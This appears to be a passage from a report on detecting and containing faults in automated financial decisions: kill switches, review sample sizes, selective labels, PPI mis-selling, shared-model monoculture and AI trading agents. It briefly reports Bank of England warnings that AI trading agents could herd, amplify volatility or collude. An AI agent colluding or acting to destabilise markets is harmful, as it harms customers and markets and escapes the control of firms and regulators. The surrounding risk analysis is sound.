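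The argument for setting limits in advance is about as strong for payments as it is for trading. The bank could cap what an agent may pay per customer and per day, and pause the agent if the total looks wrong. The FCA said in November 2026 that agents need clear limits, but it said so in examples of good practice, which are weaker than the kind of rule Citigroup broke.

Savings fall somewhere in between. Mills expects that if enough people hand their finances to agents, money could move continuously between accounts as each agent looks for the best deal. Moving cash between instant-access accounts is easy to reverse, with the loss of a few days' interest. Closing a fixed-rate account early can incur a penalty, and money taken out of a tax-free savings account by ordinary withdrawal may lose its tax-free status. An agent could reasonably make the reversible moves by itself and ask before making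 the others, but somebody would have to decide in advance which moves are which.

Fraud blocks are as fast as trades, but a bank can usually lift one within minutes. Switching off the whole fraud model is harder, because the bank must then either let thieves' payments through or refuse everyone's. A trading firm that cancels all its orders mainly loses business. A kill switch is useful for a system like the bank's only if there is something to fall back on, such as last month's version of the model or a short list of simple rules.

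Lending is much slower than any of these. The lender with the faulty model makes an extra wrong decision about once every 14 minutes. If its staff took 45 minutes to switch the model off after learning of the problem, as long as Knight's disaster lasted, they would let through about three more wrong decisions, so a switch that worked in one second would save only about £900. Nearly all of the £2.7 million loss builds up over the 90 days, most of which pass before anyone knows there is a fault.

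Limits like those used in trading would not help much either. A computer can reject a $444 billion order for its size alone, without knowing what the trader intended. But a wrongly refused loan application looks just like a rightly refused one, and the extra mistakes would barely change the overall refusal rate, as at the smaller lender.

Cautious release is one trading control that does carry over well. If the lender tried the new version on 5% of applicants, the fault would produce five extra wrong decisions a day. If the fault took 60 days to detect either way, it would harm 300 people instead of 6,000. The reduction would be somewhat smaller in practice, because the lender might need a longer trial to detect the fault among fewer cases. But the precaution takes few resources, does not depend on the technology, and does not require anyone to predict what will go wrong.

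Lending decisions are also easier to correct one by one. A lender can write to people it wrongly refused and offer them the loan, although some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by then. Someone it wrongly approved normally has 14 days to withdraw from the agreement and repay the money.

Customer service is harder to classify. A chatbot answers in a second, but a wrong answer about the deadline for an insurance claim does no harm until the deadline passes. An insurer that finds the mistake a week before the deadline can correct it by texting everyone affected, but if it finds the mistake a day after, those customers have lost their claims unless it accepts them late. The time available to correct the mistake depends on the deadline, which may differ for each customer the chatbot misled.

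## How long a harmful outcome takes to detect

The larger lender's fault was assumed to last 90 days. In practice, most of that time would pass before anyone detected the fault. Detection can be slow because the outcome may take months to appear, or because the firm may be checking too few decisions or the wrong ones.

### Why bad outcomes arrive late

Suppose the larger lender approves 14,000 of its 20,000 daily applicants, and a fault makes an extra 0.5% of those loans, or 70 a day, go bad within five months. The lender has a repayment record for every loan, so it doesn't need to take samples, but it can't count the extra defaults until the first day's loans are five months old. By then it has made about 10,500 of these extra bad loans. Missed first payments would give it a warning after a month, when the total was about 2,100, though many people who later default make the first few payments.

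Unfair prices may never show up in repayment data. A borrower who pays 14% cannot see that someone with the same income and credit history pays 11%. Both repay on time, so arrears do not rise, and neither knows of a reason to complain. Only someone with both borrowers' records can see the difference.

Only a minority of customers notice a problem and think it worth complaining about. If one in 50 of the 100 extra customers harmed each day complains, the lender gets two extra complaints a day. If it normally gets about 40 a day, with the usual random variation, it would need about nine weeks of figures to be reasonably sure that complaints had risen. By then the fault would have harmed about 6,300 people.

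### The applicants a lender turns away

A wrongly refused loan applicant leaves no repayment record, so no later event shows that the refusal was wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision they want to judge also determines whose outcomes they can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court.

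Lenders can lack repayment records for most of their applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender, for applications made in 2012. Of 390,644 applicants, 53,367 got a loan and 8,644 of those defaulted. The other 337,277 have no repayment record. LendingClub required a minimum credit score of 660 that year and made no loans to the 180,903 applicants below that score or the 23,097 with no standard score, so its own data cannot show whether 660 was the right cutoff. Above the cutoff, some applicants who resembled the refused ones did get loans.

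A lender that tests its model only on approved borrowers can reach the wrong conclusion about fairness. Suppose a model underestimates the incomes of weekly-paid people. The few it still approves earn more than it estimates, so they repay unusually well. In the lender's data, weekly-paid borrowers would then default less than anyone else, which may mean that the lender held them to a higher standard. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that researchers have found this kind of distortion in credit models, affecting measures of both accuracy and fairness.

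*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) studied missing outcomes using real consumer loan applications. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those who got loans. The researchers simulated both loan approvals and defaults, so they knew whether each applicant would default. They compared methods that estimate the missing outcomes with the usual practice of learning only from funded loans. Results for all applicants differed from those for funded applicants alone, so a lender has to account for missing outcomes when testing a model as well as when building it.

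Lenders can fill in some of the missing records from credit reference agencies, which may later show whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid. But this takes months, and it leaves out people whom every lender refused. A lender could also approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would have refused. If it approved ten a day, 30% of them defaulted and each default cost £2,000, it would lose about £2.2 million a year, before counting interest from those who repaid. It could not fairly include people who clearly couldn't afford the loan, so it would learn most about borderline refusals.

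Another method relies on disagreement between decision-makers. If a lender assigns applications to underwriters roughly at random, a lenient underwriter will approve some applicants a strict one would have refused, and their repayments provide evidence about the strict underwriter's refusals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tested this idea on 10,459 approved home loan applications, hiding some of the outcomes to imitate refusals. Its methods did not clearly beat learning from the visible outcomes alone, though one tended to give more stable results. A lender that replaces its underwriters with one model loses this evidence, because the model gives the same answer to all applicants in the same position.

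### How many decisions a lender has to check

Reviewers can detect some errors without a repayment record. For example, they can check an applicant's payslips and see that the model misread their income. They can find misapplied criteria this way, but they cannot tell whether the lender's criteria turn away people who would have repaid.

Suppose the larger lender has its staff review a random sample of its 20,000 daily decisions. As before, the faulty update has raised the model's error rate from 1% to 1.5%. The number of reviews needed to notice the rise, *m*, is approximately

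*m* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the normal error rate and *p*₁ is the faulty one. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the lender an 80% chance of detecting the faulty rate. With rates of 0.01 and 0.015, the numerator is about 0.0707 and the denominator is 0.000025, so the lender needs about 2,830 reviews.

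At 50 reviews a day, that takes about 57 days, during which the fault harms about 5,660 extra customers. At 1,000 a day, it takes under three days, and the fault harms about 283. The 90 days assumed earlier would correspond to about 31 reviews a day.

The number of people harmed before the lender notices depends only on the share of decisions it reviews. It needs 2,830 reviews to notice, and because an extra 0.5% of decisions are wrong, those reviews will include about 14 extra mistakes. If it reviews one decision in 20, the total is about 20 times as many, or 283. A lender that made 2,000 decisions a day and reviewed the same share would harm the same number of people, but would take 28 days to notice instead of three. Higher volume therefore speeds up detection as much as it speeds up harm, provided that the number of reviews grows in proportion.

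The trouble is cost. If a review takes 20 minutes, 50 a day keeps about two people busy and 1,000 a day about 42.

Faults that affect only some customers are much harder to find. Suppose a fault raises the error rate from 1% to 1.5% for 5% of applicants and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The overall rate rises only to 1.025%. To detect that increase, the lender would need nearly a million reviews, which would take about two years and eight months at 1,000 a day. It would need far fewer if it knew which group to check.

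| | Fault affects everyone | Fault affects 5%, random reviews sorted by group | Fault affects 5%, all reviews on that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews a day | 57 days, 5,660 harmed | about 3 years, 5,660 harmed | 57 days, 283 harmed |
| 1,000 reviews a day | under 3 days, 283 harmed | 57 days, 283 harmed | under 3 days, 14 harmed |

The lender rarely knows which group to look at. If it compares 20 groups with the same 5% limit on false alarms, there is a 64% chance that at least one group without a fault will set off the alarm. Bringing that chance back to about 5% takes roughly 5,800 reviews per group, about twice as many. A serious fault in a small group is easier to find. If all 100 extra mistakes a day fell on the same 5% of applicants, their error rate would rise from 1% to 11%, and about 30 reviews of that group would probably reveal it.

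These figures are a little optimistic, because the lender has a one-in-five chance of missing the fault in its first 2,830 reviews and having to start again. A lender that reviews 1,000 decisions a day would also run this test about 129 times a year and get about six false alarms. A much stricter threshold could cut these to about one every 18 years, but the lender would then need about 6,700 reviews, and the fault would harm about 670 people instead of 283 before it was detected. A regulator that pooled reviews from several firms with the same fault could reach the required number sooner.

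### Payment protection insurance

Harm can take much longer to detect when nobody checks for it, and knowing about it may help little, as the largest mis-selling scandal in British finance shows. Payment protection insurance covers a borrower's repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job. Lenders sold it widely between 1990 and 2009, alongside loans, mortgages and credit cards. Many buyers could never have made a successful claim, for example because they were self-employed or already ill, and some did not know they had bought the insurance. A customer might discover the problem only after losing a job, and most never made a claim.

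Consumer groups and journalists criticised the policies from the 1990s onwards. In September 2005 the charity Citizens Advice published a report called *Protection Racket* and made a super-complaint to the Office of Fair Trading, which enforced competition and consumer protection law at the time. A super-complaint is a formal complaint by an approved consumer body about a whole market, and the Office had 90 days to respond.

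The FSA had become responsible for insurance sales in January 2005. Its first review of payment protection insurance, published that November, found poor selling practices, and further reviews in 2006 and 2007 found continuing failures. The FSA also fined a number of firms, including the bank Alliance & Leicester (£7 million in October 2008). Meanwhile the Office of Fair Trading studied the market and in February 2007 referred it to the Competition Commission, which investigated for almost two years. In January 2009 the Commission proposed to ban lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. Barclays challenged the ban, and the Commission's remedies took full effect only in 2012.

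In February 2009 the FSA asked lenders to stop selling the most heavily criticised policies by the end of May. Under these policies, the lender added the full price of the insurance to a personal loan at the start and charged interest on it.

The FSA then made firms reconsider past sales, under rules that took effect in December 2010. The British Bankers' Association argued in court that the regulator could not use its broad principles to demand compensation from firms beyond what its detailed sales rules required. The High Court rejected the challenge in April 2011, and the banks dropped the case the next month. The FSA could therefore apply its principles to conduct that the banks said the detailed rules had allowed, as the FCA's supporters would expect.

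Firms paid out £22.2 billion between April 2011 and November 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016), and more than 12 million customers received compensation. The FCA set a deadline of August 2019 for complaints, and total payouts eventually passed £38 billion.

For roughly the first fifteen years, the main cause of delay was that no regulator had measured the harm, although the evidence was in firms' own files. An insurer knew how little it paid out in claims, and a lender could have compared its customers' jobs with the terms of the policies it had sold them. From 2005, the delay continued mainly because regulators were slow to act on the super-complaint and the FSA's own findings. The FSA did not ask firms to withdraw the worst policies until more than three years later. UK Parliament's page for a later inquiry, *Financial services mis-selling*,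 quotes the FSA as saying that "stronger action sooner could have limited the growth of the problem".

Three years and eight months passed between the super-complaint and the date by which the FSA wanted lenders to stop selling the worst policies. If the larger hypothetical lender took that long to act on a reported fault, its model would harm about 135,000 people, at 100 extra wrong decisions a day. The lender could switch the model off the day the fault was reported, and would probably want to if it was losing good customers because of the fault. But payment protection insurance was very profitable, and a firm may be equally slow to act on a fault that makes it money.

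Complaints gave almost no early warning. Mis-selling accounted for 25% of customers' complaints to financial firms in 2010 and 59% in 2014, although the widespread selling had ended in 2009. Complaints rose after people learned from the court ruling and the publicity about compensation that they might have been harmed.

The National Audit Office concluded in 2016 that, even after the scandal, the regulator, the FCA, could not know whether its work was reducing mis-selling overall. In May, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee urged the FCA and the Treasury to "do more to know how much mis-selling is happening now", according to Wired-Gov's *Action needed now to protect taxpayers from further mis-selling* (2016). The Consumer Duty now makes firms responsible for much of that monitoring.

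### Testing a model while it runs

Automated decisions should be easier to monitor than the conversations used to sell payment protection insurance, many of which left no reliable record. A lender can store every input and output of its model, and can test the model in ways that no one could test a person.

A lender could take 1,000 recent applications, change "weekly" to "monthly" pay while keeping each applicant's annual income the same, and run the model again. If 100 decisions changed, the lender would know within minutes that the model treated weekly-paid people differently. No applicant would have to be harmed first, and the missing repayment records would not matter. A human underwriter would probably notice the repeated application, or decide differently for an unrelated reason such as the time of day. The test finds only differences that somebody thought to look for, and it needs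 up-to-date records.

AI can also do the reviewing, as with the bank's complaint calls. Suppose the AI reviewer is as accurate as in that example, noticing 80% of mistakes and wrongly flagging 2% of sound decisions. The share of decisions it flags would rise from 2.78% to 3.17% when the fault began. Because so many flags are false, the lender would need about 11,500 reviews to notice the rise, four times as many as with perfect reviewers. But if the AI reviewed all 20,000 decisions a day, it would complete that many in about 14 hours, when the fault had harmed about 57 people. Reviewing every decision with a less accurate reviewer can therefore detect a fault much sooner than reviewing a small sample accurately. The calculation assumes that the AI reviewer's error rate stays steady and that it doesn't share the model's faults.

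Lenders can also look for trouble in the inputs, without waiting for any outcome. Credit analysts have long used the population stability index, which compares the current distribution of applicants across bands, such as income ranges, with the distribution in an earlier period. For each band, the analyst subtracts the old share of applicants from the new share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum of these products. By convention, an index below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change.

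At the smaller lender, 200 of the 2,000 daily applicants are paid weekly. Suppose 10% of all applicants normally fall into the lowest income band, and the new data format raises that share to 30% among weekly-paid applicants. Across all applicants, the share rises only to 12%, which gives an index of about 0.004, and the lender sees nothing unusual. For weekly-paid applicants alone, the index is about 0.27, and the lender could see the change on the first day. It would still know only that the recorded incomes had changed. A recession or a new advertising campaign could produce the same index, so a person would have to investigate.

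Laboratory tests of such methods are weak evidence of how quickly working lenders find faults. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* both used past applications with simulated gaps, so their results could be checked. A live lender can't check its results this way, and its customers, data suppliers and model may all change during the test. Firms' actual monitoring is better evidence of how long detection takes in practice.

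### What firms monitor

*Outcomes monitoring* (FCA, 2026), published on 27 July, reviews how firms monitor outcomes, based on their board reports, their replies to the FCA's information requests, and a survey of 56 firms. It covers monitoring in general, not only of AI, but firms have to find AI faults with the same information.

Some firms relied on lagging indicators, which change only after the harm has happened. Some could not show how outcomes differed between groups of customers. One reported a single figure for all its vulnerable customers, combining people in poor health, people short of money and people going through an event such as a bereavement. It said the numbers were too low to divide further. The sample calculation shows why that is a real difficulty, but a firm in this position could still review every case in its smallest groups.

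Many firms also set thresholds without explaining why crossing them would indicate a poor outcome. An arbitrary threshold can make a check almost useless. If a lender reviewed 100 decisions a month and raised an alarm when it found three or more mistakes, it would do so in about 8% of normal months and only about 19% of months with the fault.

The review also describes better practice. One firm examined the applicants it had rejected and found that some of its marketing channels were sending it people without enough income or savings for its product, so it ended two paid marketing partnerships. It didn't check whether it had refused the right people, but most firms ignore rejected applicants. Another firm, which sold high-risk products, compared what customers paid in with their declared income and individually reviewed anyone above a set limit. This let it act before losses showed up in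 complaints or arrears. Some firms reported customers' outcomes to their boards throughout the year instead of once.

One firm added a chat service and used AI to direct customers to the right team and spot signs of vulnerability. Its average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes over six months, and its average time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. Faster service helps customers, but these figures measure only speed. A chatbot that instantly gave wrong answers would also reduce the first response time, and might reduce the resolution time if customers believed the answers.

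The FCA chose these examples to teach other firms and did not say how many firms had each weakness, so the review cannot show how common good monitoring is. The 2026 survey gives a rough idea for AI, with only about half of firms reporting ongoing monitoring. Limited transparency into suppliers' systems may be one reason, as DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents saw it as a constraint on using those systems. A lender can still monitor the decisions of a model it can't see into, but it will find it harder to work out what to fix.

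Harm can also still continue after detection because a firm fails to fix it. One firm in the FCA's review found that its live chat was confusing customers and failing to settle their problems at the first attempt. It agreed to train staff, set clearer expectations and improve how it escalated difficult cases, but later evidence showed that staff were still passing customers from one person to another. The FCA found stronger evidence of improvement at firms that tested whether a remedy had worked.

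## When many firms fail in the same way at once

A lender that monitors only its own customers can miss a harm that appears only when several lenders are compared. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would have repaid, and a million such people apply to all five. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse a given person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so about ten people get no loan. If the lenders share a model, they refuse the same people, and 100,000 get no loan.

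| | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals at each lender | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong refusals in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People refused at least once | about 410,000 | 100,000 |
| People refused by all five | 10 | 100,000 |

A regulator that checks lenders one at a time sees only the first two rows, so even if it audited every figure, it could not tell whether the lenders share a model. Sharing a model adds no mistakes, and it reduces the number of people who suffer one from 410,000 to 100,000. But nearly all of the 410,000 can get a loan from another lender, while the 100,000 are refused by every lender.

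The Consumer Duty gives no lender a clear reason to worry about many lenders wrongly refusing the same people. It makes each lender responsible for its own customers, and a lender that bought the best model on the market has done nothing unreasonable. A lender also can't see whom its competitors refused. A test before launch would miss the problem too, because the model would show the same 10% error rate at each lender.

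Real lenders fall somewhere between the two columns. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two systems are wrong about the same case:

joint errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10%, the share wrongly refused by both is 1% if the errors are independent, 3.7% if their correlation is 0.3, and 10% if it is 1.

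The correlation between each pair of lenders is not enough to work out how often five lenders will all refuse the same good applicant, so somebody has to count the people whom all five refuse. Suppose every pair has a correlation of 0.3. If that is because all five rely on one shared record for 30% of applicants and judge the rest separately, they will all refuse about 3% of good applicants. If it is because some people are harder for any lender to judge, the figure could be about 0.8%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the general point that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole group fails together.

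### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call heavy reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that such reliance can make decisions worse even if the algorithm is good. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates with a common algorithm or with its own, less accurate judgement. Each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two together may hire worse people than if both had used their own judgement, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistakes.

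In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured this kind of exclusion by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For the five lenders with a shared model, that ratio is 10,000. In tests on standard datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than chance would predict. Building systems on the same large general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. So two lenders with different models could still refuse the same people if both models were trained on the same credit records.

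The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers through one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, and a model for each job recommended about 58% of its applicants on average. Employers usually rejected the rest without a person looking at the application.

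Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation for any of them. If each application had an independent 42% chance of failing, the figure would be about one in 6,000. That comparison is crude, because some jobs reject more people than others, but the researchers also found that more people were rejected for every job they applied for than chance would explain. Other researchers had earlier sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found that the pattern of rejections matched what independent employers would produce.

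Outcomes overlapped at pymetrics because it used 42 of its models at more than one company, and because it stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. One poor set of results could therefore count against somebody at many employers. In a simulation where every applicant applied for every job, each applicant got at least one recommendation. But to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would need to apply for 25 jobs, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

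Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because a candidate rejected by one firm may be hired by another. A shared algorithm shuts out more people only if each firm accepts everyone above a set score, because then the number of places can vary.

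Lending looks more like the fixed-score case. LendingClub, for example, refused everyone with a credit score below 660. A lender with a yearly lending target might lower its cutoff to meet it, but most lenders would rather lend less than lend to people they expect to default.

Hedden and Raghavan's stronger argument is that a single algorithm gives an investigator one place to look for discrimination and one thing to fix. A shared model may also be better than the models it replaces. If it wrongly refused 4% of good applicants instead of 10%, the five lenders would make 200,000 wrong refusals instead of 500,000. But about 40,000 people would have nowhere to borrow, compared with ten before. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for a streaming service's recommendations but hesitate over it for mortgages.

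### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers helps lenders avoid a monoculture only if the suppliers' models fail on different people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes on large sets of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a harder set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

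These percentages do not carry over directly to lending. A lender only says yes or no, so two lenders that wrongly refuse the same person have always made the same mistake. The more useful figure is how often several models are wrong about the same case, which varies widely with the task. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times what the researchers' statistical model predicted from the correlations. But each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

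Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm picked one of several different models, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, so 20% is not a rate of wrong rejections. In the simulation, applying for 30 jobs instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to get a job if the firms chose independently, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

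Choosing models from different families (groups of related models) seems to help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs drawn from 15 models both accepted the same false statement. With one way of reading the models' verdicts, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But same-family pairs accepted the same false statement only slightly more often, 9.8% of the time compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a lender might do more good by buying a more accurate model than by buying one from a different family.

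Shared errors can also undermine checks on decisions. A lender might ask several models to review a refusal and trust them if they agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often confirmed the mistake.

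Many credit models are statistical formulas fitted to a lender's own records, so research on language models has little bearing on them. That research applies more directly to chatbots and to systems that read payslips or claimants' letters, for which lenders and insurers are more likely to use one of a few large models.

### Shared scores before AI

The most natural objection to treating this as a new problem is that firms shared suppliers long before they used AI. British lenders mostly get their credit records from three agencies, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, and many American lenders have used the FICO credit score since it came out in 1989. The independent column in the first table therefore never described real lending. If shared credit records already lead all five lenders to refuse the same 2% of good applicants, a common model would raise that to 10%. That is a fivefold increase,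 compared with the 10,000-fold increase implied by the independent column.

The older arrangement also went wrong. For about three weeks in March and April 2022, a coding error at Equifax in the United States changed the credit scores it sent to lenders for millions of people. Equifax said the scores of fewer than 300,000 of them moved by 25 points or more. The lenders had made no mistake and had good reason to trust the scores. Most of the affected people could not have known why a lender had refused them or charged them more.

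So firms can share a fault without using AI. But people have a legal right to see their credit records and dispute errors in them, and someone refused by five lenders usually knows to look there. If the five lenders share a supplier's model, the applicant has no equivalent record to check, and the supplier may update the model more often than anyone revised a credit score.

### How a shared fault could spread

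Mills argues that the biggest change for the FCA to monitor is in the system as a whole. One danger is that a shared supplier has an outage or a security breach, or that its model gets worse. In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A model update that made lending decisions slightly worse would be harder to notice than those crashes, because the systems would keep running.

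Similar models could also act alike without any of them malfunctioning. Mills gives the example of firms withdrawing together from the same group of customers. If several insurers' models all rated flats above restaurants as bad risks, the owners might be unable to get cover at any price, even though each insurer had made a defensible choice. Lenders with similar models might deepen a recession by all cutting credit at once. The Bank of England warned in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misprice credit and leave some households and businesses without a service.

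Regulators may also not know which firms depend on which supplier, or how heavily. Not knowing this makes every other shared failure harder to find, as a calculation about small signals shows.

### Adding up small signals

Suppose 20 lenders use one supplier's model, and each has staff review 300 of its decisions a month. Normally 1% of decisions are wrong, so each lender finds about three mistakes. An update raises the error rate to 1.5%, and each lender then finds four or five. A manager would have little reason to raise an alarm, because a lender would find five or more mistakes in nearly one in five normal months.

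The 20 lenders together normally find 60 mistakes in 6,000 reviews, but 90 after the update. Chance alone would produce 90 or more only about once in several thousand months. The table's last column divides the rise by the standard deviation, which measures how much the total usually varies by chance. A result above 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Whose reviews | Reviews a month | Mistakes in a normal month | Mistakes after the update | Rise in standard deviations |
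|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lender | 300 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 lenders, all using the model | 6,000 | 60 | 90 | 3.9 |
| 20 lenders, only 5 using the model | 6,000 | 60 | 67.5 | 1.0 |
| Only the 5 that use it | 1,500 | 15 | 22.5 | 1.9 |

The signal grows with the square root of the number of lenders that share the fault, so 20 lenders make it about 4.5 times as strong. But if only five of the 20 use the faulty model, including the other 15 obscures it. If the regulator knew which five to combine, the signal would reach 3.9 standard deviations after four months, compared with about 20 months for one lender alone. The regulator needs a list of which firms use which model, and ideally the date of each update. Asking firms for that list would cost little compared with the near-real-time supervision that Mills proposes, and would make that supervision much more useful.

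Pooled data can also hide faults. Across all its customers, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test for discrimination, which compares a group's rate with that of the most successful group. Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately and found that about 11% of jobs failed for Black applicants. A regulator would need to examine its data by firm, by product and by supplier, because a fault may be visible at only one of those levels.

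Even a well-designed count of mistakes would not find the people every lender refuses, because it counts decisions rather than people. Credit reference agencies come closer to finding them, since they record most formal loan applications and the accounts people go on to open. The FCA could ask them how many people applied to five lenders in a month and opened no account. Some of those people would have been bad risks, and others would have changed their minds, but a jump in the number just after a supplier's update would be worth investigating.

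Fairness checks have the same weakness when each firm applies them alone. In a simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), every component treated people equally according to its own estimate of their risk and passed every check, while the gap in approval rates between groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. The components shared signals that measured one group less accurately. The researchers built the simulation to show that this could happen, so it doesn't show how often it does.

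### AI agents in markets

The Bank of England is more concerned about many systems buying, selling or moving money at the same time than about wrong refusals. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might require new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion between agents (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

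The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. It also says AI is connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and suppliers. According to Business Quarter, the Committee thought agents could speed up deposit withdrawals and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended.

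Suppose 200,000 of a bank's customers each keep £10,000 there and use agents built on the same model. If a worrying headline leads those agents to move the money, £2 billion could leave overnight. The bank might run short of cash even though each agent had served its own customer sensibly. The Committee judged that firms had so far made only limited use of agents in functions important to the whole system, and asked for stronger safeguards as agents gain more authority.

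Experiments give some reason to doubt that AI traders would behave worse than people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), by two Federal Reserve researchers, repeats a classic experiment in which traders take turns to buy or sell an asset. Each trader gets a usually correct private hint about the asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds by ignoring the hint and copying the crowd. The human version used finance professionals, and the AI version used 32 simulated traders, each giving the average answer of four language models.

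The AI traders followed their own hints 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, according to a summary in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Chains of copying appeared in 0% to 9% of the AI traders' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. In other experiments, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders mostly kept prices near an asset's underlying value, whereas people tend to produce bubbles and crashes.

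This is good evidence that language models don't copy one another as readily as people do, but weaker evidence that they will act differently from one another. Hansen and Lee gave their traders separate hints. In a real market, a thousand agents that read the same news through the same model would in effect all get the same hint and, by following it, make the same trade. The 2025 experiments showed a trace of this, since the AI traders finished with more similar portfolios than people did.

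Other simulations are less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders showed pronounced human-like tendencies in a market without people. A survey of the field, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), describes a simulation of up to 1,000 investors in which optimism spread and inflated bubbles, and another in which similar instructions led agents to trade alike. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings when shown them. The survey concludes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. Herding would concern regulators most in a crisis, but no experiment has tested whether AI traders herd more then, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*.

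The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language models in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. It was still under way when the BIS last updated the project's page in June 2026. *Machine Spirits* (2026) argues that such work has to study mixtures of different agents, because interactions between different strategies can make markets unstable.

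### Critical third parties in practice

Britain's main tool for overseeing suppliers that many firms share is the critical third party regime. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, and the regime now covers the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A designated supplier must show that it can keep its important services running, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and the firms it serves. The firms that use these suppliers remain responsible for their own resilience.

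This should help with outages. A bank may plan to switch to another cloud supplier in an emergency, and each such plan may look sound by itself. But if 30 banks switched to the same supplier on the same morning, it might not have room for them all. Only someone who could see all 30 plans would notice the problem beforehand. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, pointed out in summer 2026 that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, but said getting the regime working was still important.

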